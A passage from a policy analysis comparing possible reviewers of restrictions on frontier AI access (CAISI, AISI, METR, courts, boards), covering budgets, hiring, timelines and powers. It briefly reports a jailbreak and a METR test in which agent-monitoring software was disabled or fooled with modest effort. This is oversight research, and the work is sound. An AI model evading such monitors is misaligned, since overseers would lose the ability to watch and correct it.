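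| Money | $10 million a year from Congress, plus part of a loan | £66 million a year | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months |
| Work completed | More than 40 evaluations by July 2026 | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 | In 2026, two pre-release evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk claims and a report on four developers, among other work |

The amounts of completed work are hard to compare because METR's report on four developers was a much bigger job than testing one model. The gap in funding is clearer. AISI has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and in October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

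CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, including its share of the loan, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Before Mythos Preview appeared, the White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks a limited CAISI would need $26 million to run basic evaluations, and a fully equipped one would need $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte says CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

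CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the government hired and fired a director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent agency is now also its acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials, about a tenth of the staff, would move to the White House. Some people told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money, but a team that keeps losing managers will struggle to respond within three days.

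Pay makes recruitment harder. IFP bases its budget on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and says senior researchers would need more. AISI mostly offers between £65,000 and £145,000. A METR job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offers $286,000 to $503,000. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, so the advertisement is a rough guide to what developers pay in cash. Unlike a nonprofit, developers can also offer shares.

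Even at those salaries, METR cannot find enough people. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times over but was short of talent, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview. A bigger budget for CAISI might therefore only move testers from METR to CAISI. Rasser would let his agency pay above the federal scale and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories, which would at least draw on a different group of people. Britain has made a similar exception for AISI. In the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, credits a special hiring process with helping it compete for sought-after specialists.

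### What testers cannot settle

METR and AISI have different technical expertise. METR concentrates on AI that automates research or works against its developers, while most of the year's access disputes were about hacking. AISI's expertise is more relevant to those disputes, since it tests for cyber misuse and draws some of its staff from British intelligence.

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These findings reflect its testers' skill, but a reviewer cannot settle an access dispute from test results alone. If every leading model has serious gaps, finding one in Fable 5 is no reason to restrict only Fable 5. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and whether a narrower measure would be enough.

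Choosing who receives a model requires another kind of knowledge. Weeks after the release of Mythos Preview, the US agency that helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure still did not have access, according to IFP. To notice that omission, a reviewer would have had to know what the agency does and who relied on it, which testing the model would not have shown. Legal judgement is also a separate skill, as Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon showed.

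People with legal and distributional expertise are much easier to find than testers. Many lawyers can judge whether a restriction is proportionate, and many hospital security chiefs know which software their hospitals cannot run without. A review body should therefore not spend its testers' time reading applications.

### The June shutdown against the clock

Suppose each candidate had received the case on June 12, the day of Lutnick's letter, and worked at its proposed or usual pace. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30.

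| Reviewer | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Rasser's emergency team | 72 hours | June 15 |
| AISI, at its reported pace for Mythos | 6 days | June 18 |
| Standing board like Meta's, expedited | 2 to 30 days | June 14 to July 12 |
| Court, preliminary order | 17 days | June 29 |
| Independent research-ethics board | About 3 weeks | July 3 |
| METR, at its pace inside Anthropic this autumn | 11 weeks | August 28 |
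| Export-licensing committees | Up to 90 days | September 10 |
| Standing board, ordinary case | Up to 90 days | September 10 |
| Court, final ruling | 171 days | November 30 |

By June 15, a technical team could have answered the most important question, whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything new. But quick tests are better at ruling out a new danger than at proving one. AISI found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. It warned in July that low-budget evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If the small Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the same exploit in an hour, that is enough to rule out a new danger. If no other model writes it in three days, one might still do so with more computing power.

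The six days AISI took may overstate how fast it can work, because it often gets models before release and could have prepared. The June order would have barred its British staff from using the models. Any law that relies on outside testers needs to exempt them from the restriction under review.

An expedited board could have ruled on whether a worldwide shutdown was too broad, but only after somebody else had run the tests, so a ruling after two days would have been a guess. An ethics board would have finished three days after the restriction ended. An ombudsman who handles individual complaints would have been little help with a shutdown that affected every customer.

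The court times come from Anthropic's California case against the Pentagon. At the same pace, a lawsuit filed on June 12 would have produced a preliminary order one day before Commerce acted. Legion sued on June 23, so it would have waited until July 10 for one. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but a judge given a vague letter, a national security claim and no independent tests would have had good reason to hesitate.

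The export committees would have been too slow even if everyone had met the deadlines. Commerce would have had until June 21 to refer an application, and the other departments could still have been writing their recommendations three weeks after the models became available again. The FRONTIER Act, which is meant to restrain officials, might not have been quicker. Its 45-day provisional order could have lasted until July 27, although Anthropic could have demanded a hearing before then.

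METR's eleven weeks are the least fair comparison, because it was studying a broad question about the speed of Anthropic's research. Narrower work takes less time. In the spring, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing the software that Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents, and could disable or fool it with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, so it could publish its evaluation on June 26, the day OpenAI gave the model to its first customers. In June, a reviewer that already knew Fable 5 would have had a large advantage over one that first had to ask for access.

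### A restriction with no end date

Slower reviewers become useful when a developer withholds a model indefinitely. If METR had started an eleven-week review of Anthropic's pause on November 30, it would finish on February 15, 2027. A standing board would finish an ordinary case by February 28. Anthropic has given no date for ending the pause, so either finding could still affect it.

With the extra time, testers could use larger computing budgets and try to break the new filters, while the board could read internal documents and compare refused applications with successful ones. Once the testers had built their tasks, they could rerun them each month on the withheld model and its newest competitors. Each rerun should take days instead of weeks.

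A review can still come too late. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a withheld model has a similar lead, an eleven-week review would use up between a third and two-thirds of the time in which the restriction could do much good. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released the newer Fable 5 to the public 63 days later, so an eleven-week METR review begun at the announcement would have finished two weeks after that release.

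A hospital that is refused access may not be able to wait long for a review, because attackers could exploit a flaw that the model would have found. Complaints from applicants therefore need a deadline of a few weeks, even when the wider restriction may last for months.

### Which mistakes can be undone

The case for giving a reviewer little power over releases is that a mistaken release can do irreversible harm. Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but attackers would keep any exploits they had already obtained, and victims could not undo a theft or a hospital shutdown. This risk is the best argument for a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act.

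A mistaken restriction may do lasting damage, even though officials can lift it with a letter, as Commerce did. Organisations with early access repair their systems, train staff and build products while their competitors wait. They also have a reason to argue for keeping access limited to a few. Some customers will leave for good. Rasser fears that each unpredictable shutdown pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Lifting an order also does not reopen a company that has closed in the meantime, as Legion feared it might.

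The difference in reversibility is therefore real. It is largest for open weights, smaller for a hosted model with good logging, and very small when similar models are already on sale. It also shrinks with time, because a mistaken release does less harm as software makers fix flaws in their products and other models catch up, while the insiders' lead keeps growing. So a reviewer could reasonably accept a thin justification in the first week of a restriction and demand a much stronger one in the third month.

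### Four degrees of power

Evaluators mostly ask for the freedom to publish an opinion. METR, Apollo Research and the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want to state their findings without a company's approval, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would also rely on published verdicts. A mistaken opinion cannot release a dangerous model, so this power suits reviews of a developer's decision to withhold one. But it is easy to take away. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about a reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), but in November the institute was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News. If a law required publication, an official would have to break it to silence the reviewer.

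Yoshino and Lemos want companies to obey some decisions and reply publicly to the rest. The duty to reply works well for a long restriction or a disputed list of recipients, because the company must give reasons that others can check. However, a company can send a polite reply that commits it to nothing. Yoshino and Lemos also set no deadline, so a company could answer after the model was obsolete. Meta's 30 days would be a reasonable limit.

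Rasser and De Mooy favour letting a restriction lapse when officials fail to justify it in time. This suits government orders against hosted models, since the government has the power to act and should have to explain how it used that power. An understaffed agency at risk of missing the deadline could apply for one short extension, with published reasons, if its testers had found something serious. A lapse does little about a developer's own restriction, because Anthropic could keep declining to sell the model. The company could still promise to renew its decision publicly every 60 days.

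The most controversial power is the power to order access. A court that cancels a government restriction allows the developer to restore access, but does not force it to. Meta's board can order the company to restore a post, but the proposals by Rasser and De Mooy and the three bills in Congress would not force a developer to release a model it wants to withhold. That limit is right, because a mistaken release is hard to undo.

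The argument for an order is stronger when a developer has already given the model to many organisations and refused a similar one in breach of its own criteria. Adding one well-protected hospital to 150 organisations creates little new risk, and the developer can end the hospital's access if it misuses the model. The order might still be hard to enforce, because a reluctant developer could claim that it lacked the computing power, as officials said of Anthropic in April. An order to reconsider the application and give reasons would avoid much of this difficulty.

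Loesel's worry that officials will extract concessions has most force against a power to block releases and least against a duty to publish reasons.

### Combining the reviewers

No candidate reviewer combines testers, legal and distributional judgement, and the power to make binding decisions, so several proposals use more than one body. In the most obvious combination, a technical institute establishes the facts, a board with government and outside members rules on the restriction, and a court checks the procedure.

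The institute could have reported on June 15, in time for a board on the ten-day timetable to rule by June 22. If the board had upheld the order, a court working at Judge Lin's pace could have given a preliminary ruling around July 9. Unlike Legion's judge, that court would have had test results and written reasons to examine. Court review adds no delay for users as long as the board's ruling takes effect at once.

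CAISI should not establish the facts alone when its own department, Commerce, has imposed the restriction. A second team could repeat the tests during the same 72 hours, which would add cost but no delay. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body to accredit and fund evaluators. That body could also assign the second team, so that neither Commerce nor Anthropic chose it.

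The cost would be modest. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, ten testers on call and 20 board members and staff would cost about $10.5 million a year before computing costs, slightly more than Congress gives CAISI now. But ten testers would amount to a third of CAISI's workforce, and Barnes's experience suggests they would be hard to hire. They would need to spend most of their time on routine reviews before release, both to justify their salaries and to get to know the models before an emergency.

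Routine reviews could delay launches. Rasser answers that companies can plan for a scheduled 30-day review but not for a sudden shutdown. He adds that approval may help sales, as it did under FedRAMP, the US government's shared security approval program for cloud services, because agencies could reuse one another's checks. That would benefit large developers, but a small one might struggle to survive a month without revenue from its new model.

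The same combination can easily become too slow when a developer withholds its own model. Three weeks of testing, a 90-day board case and 30 days for the company's reply add up to 141 days. Open-weight models might have caught up by then, based on AISI's figures. Running the tests during the board's case, limiting that case to 30 days and giving the company 14 days to reply would cut the total to 44 days. A review of the November pause could then end by January 13. A court would add little, because Anthropic has no general duty to sell the model.

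Refused applicants would need something simpler, such as an ombudsman who relied on the testers' existing findings. One capability test could then support decisions on hundreds of applications without the testers reviewing each one.

Every combination of these bodies is weak where one hands the case to the next. A board may treat the testers' report as a ruling on whether the danger is too great, and a court may then defer to the board, so nobody has actually decided how much risk is acceptable. The testers could reduce this problem by reporting what the model did, what other models did and how uncertain the comparison is, without recommending a restriction. The board would then have to explain in its own words why the difference between the models justified restricting access.
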